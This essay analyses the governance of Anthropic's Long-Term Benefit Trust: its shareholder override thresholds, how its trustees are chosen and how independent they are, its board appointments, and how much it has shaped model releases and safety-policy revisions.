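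The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* draws the opposite conclusion from the same rule. It complains that Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders dislike. The trust is meant to resist people with enormous sums at stake, and a badly drafted agreement could leave it unable to do so even if everyone involved meant well. A 2024 follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined the voting thresholds in the company's charter. They slightly reassured its author, but most of the worry remained.

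The two views differ mainly over which refusals shareholders would reverse. Suppose the trust's directors block ten releases, six of them dangerous and four safe, and each refusal costs investors $5 billion. Investors who see only the cost can't tell the dangerous releases from the safe ones. If they reverse half the refusals at random, they restore, on average, two safe releases and three dangerous ones. That does good on balance only if a dangerous release does less than two-thirds as much harm as blocking a safe one. When the risk is catastrophic, a dangerous release does more harm than that, so the override would be worth having only if shareholders chose which refusals to reverse far better than chance.

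An 85 per cent threshold would at least make reversals rare. It would also let any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes protect the trust. Before the offering, the founders or a few cautious investors might have held that many.

It's unclear whether the rule survived the offering. loops found no such override in the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, which allowed the trust's special share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any override must have been in the private trust agreement. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the people who can overrule the trust are the founders and the employees.

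If the 85 per cent rule still exists and counts the general votes, no one can now use it without the founders' 50.1 per cent. Even with those votes, an override would need another 34.9 percentage points out of the remaining 49.9, or about 70 per cent of the ordinary votes, some of which the founders also own.

In either case, the new structure protects the trust much better from Wall Street than from the people who run Anthropic. This weakens Fried's case for the override, which rests on protecting investors, and it also changes the critics' case. Founders and employees understand a model's risks better than a pension fund does, so they might be better at telling a mistaken refusal from a justified one. But they include the managers whose plan the trust's directors would have refused. In terms of the four conditions, the share of refusals that hold probably depends most on whether the founders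 stay united and can win over the staff.

Fried and Reiter expected the trust's directors to fear a large majority of shareholders, but the directors may now worry more about the founders. Dependence on a few people can also help the trust, since founders who care about safety could defend it against every other shareholder. It is much harder to say whether they would do so when the trust opposes their own plans, and they have not had to make that choice in public.

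### The trustees

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this is meant to make them independent enough to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. They would profit little from a risky release, so they should be willing to refuse more releases than the managers would.

The way the trustees were selected gives some reason to doubt their independence. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Kevin Frazier, the specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders had good reason to choose carefully, because a careless choice could have left the company's future to people who didn't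 understand it. But someone who picks her own overseers will tend to pick people who already agree with her, even if she sincerely wants independent ones.

Only one of the first five trustees remains, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October 2026. One place is vacant. The trustees chose these successors themselves, though Anthropic says they consult the company when choosing.

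The trust's latest vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left after less than a year to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no evidence that he went easy on the company as a trustee. Still, other trustees now know that the people they oversee may offer them a job, which gives any trustee who wants one a reason to avoid a quarrel. A rule that made trustees wait two years before working for Anthropic would remove most of the problem. Japan's nuclear regulator has restrictions with a similar purpose.

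Critics also question the trustees' expertise. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields the trust is intended to cover, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on it. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, is known mainly for that work, but he left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

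The company can reply that the trustees' job is governance. They choose directors, and a former central banker may be an excellent judge of who can stand up to a chief executive. Stubbs advises the US government as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, and presumably knows how to question a technical report outside his own field. The trustees can also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

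That answer is fair for choosing directors but less convincing for the second condition, learning the facts. To request a useful review, the trustees have to notice that something in a report looks wrong. METR's specialists needed the confidential examples in one of Anthropic's reports to see that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. A trustee with another full-time job could read the same pages and miss the weakness. Filling the vacant seat with an experienced AI safety researcher would help a good deal, and so would a few staff who worked only for the trust.

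### What the trust has done so far

Anthropic created the trust's special share in 2023 and planned to phase in the trust's power over the board as time passed and the company raised money. The first director the trust chose, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. Its appointees became a majority on April 14, when Narasimhan joined, and Kreps resigned in May.

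The majority had lasted only a few weeks. With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote could decide most disagreements, and this was still true in early October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, while the seat was empty. Throughout this period, the trust had a legal right to control the board but did not fully use it.

Critics have long complained that the trust fills its seats slowly. Its defenders answer that it had no deadline, and that it is better to spend a few months finding the right person than to appoint the wrong one quickly. This is reasonable for a single search, but an empty seat changes who wins a vote. The trust could appoint a temporary director in the meantime, or keep a list of people who have agreed to serve.

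It is hard to tell whether the trust's choices differ from those the managers would have made. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. He, Liddell and Narasimhan are the kind of people any large technology company might want on its board. Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed Narasimhan, but she would probably have done so whether the trust had chosen him against her wishes or at her suggestion. Narasimhan may be a better choice than his lack of AI experience suggests, since he has spent years in an industry where regulators and monitoring committees regularly stop promising products. Nobody has reported a case in which the trust's directors outvoted the others.

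Advance notice of model launches may also give the trustees influence. Under earlier versions of the safety policy, they received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before the company released it. Managers who know that Bernanke or Fontaine will read a report may write it more carefully, and may fix an embarrassing weakness before sending it. If so, the trust has changed some releases without objecting to any. But the managers would have written some kind of report anyway, because their own policy required them to assess the risks.

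The most specific evidence concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it to everyone. Trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit the release. If the managers had planned a general release and the trustees persuaded them otherwise, this would be an important success for a body with no veto, and would show that advice can be enough when managers are willing to listen.

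But the managers had strong reasons of their own to limit access. Criminals could have misused the model, and a serious attack would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. The company made a similar choice with Mythos 5 in June. "Encouraged" could mean that the trustees persuaded reluctant managers to limit access, or that they approved a plan the managers already had. I think the second is more likely, because the company was similarly cautious on its own in other cases. Even a small effect could matter, for example if the trustees persuaded the managers to start with fewer partners or to wait longer before adding more.

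Anthropic's revision of its safety policy on February 24, 2026 is less encouraging. Much of the coverage described it as softening the company's commitments. An anonymous blog post, *The Trust*, argues that the revision can't be held against the trust because its appointees didn't yet have a majority on the board. The dates support part of that argument, since the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the other directors in February.

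But the trustees could already give advice, and the company normally consulted them about changes to the policy. Their role in this revision isn't public. If they supported it, they wanted much the same as the managers on this question. If they objected, the managers went ahead anyway. The trust altered the outcome only if the trustees won changes to an earlier draft that would have gone further.

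Two months later, another revision gave the trustees their briefings and review rights. The trustees might have demanded these because they felt the company had ignored them in February, or managers preparing to sell shares to the public might have offered them to make the trust look stronger to investors and regulators. The new rights are useful either way, but they are better evidence of the trust's influence if the trustees had to fight for them.
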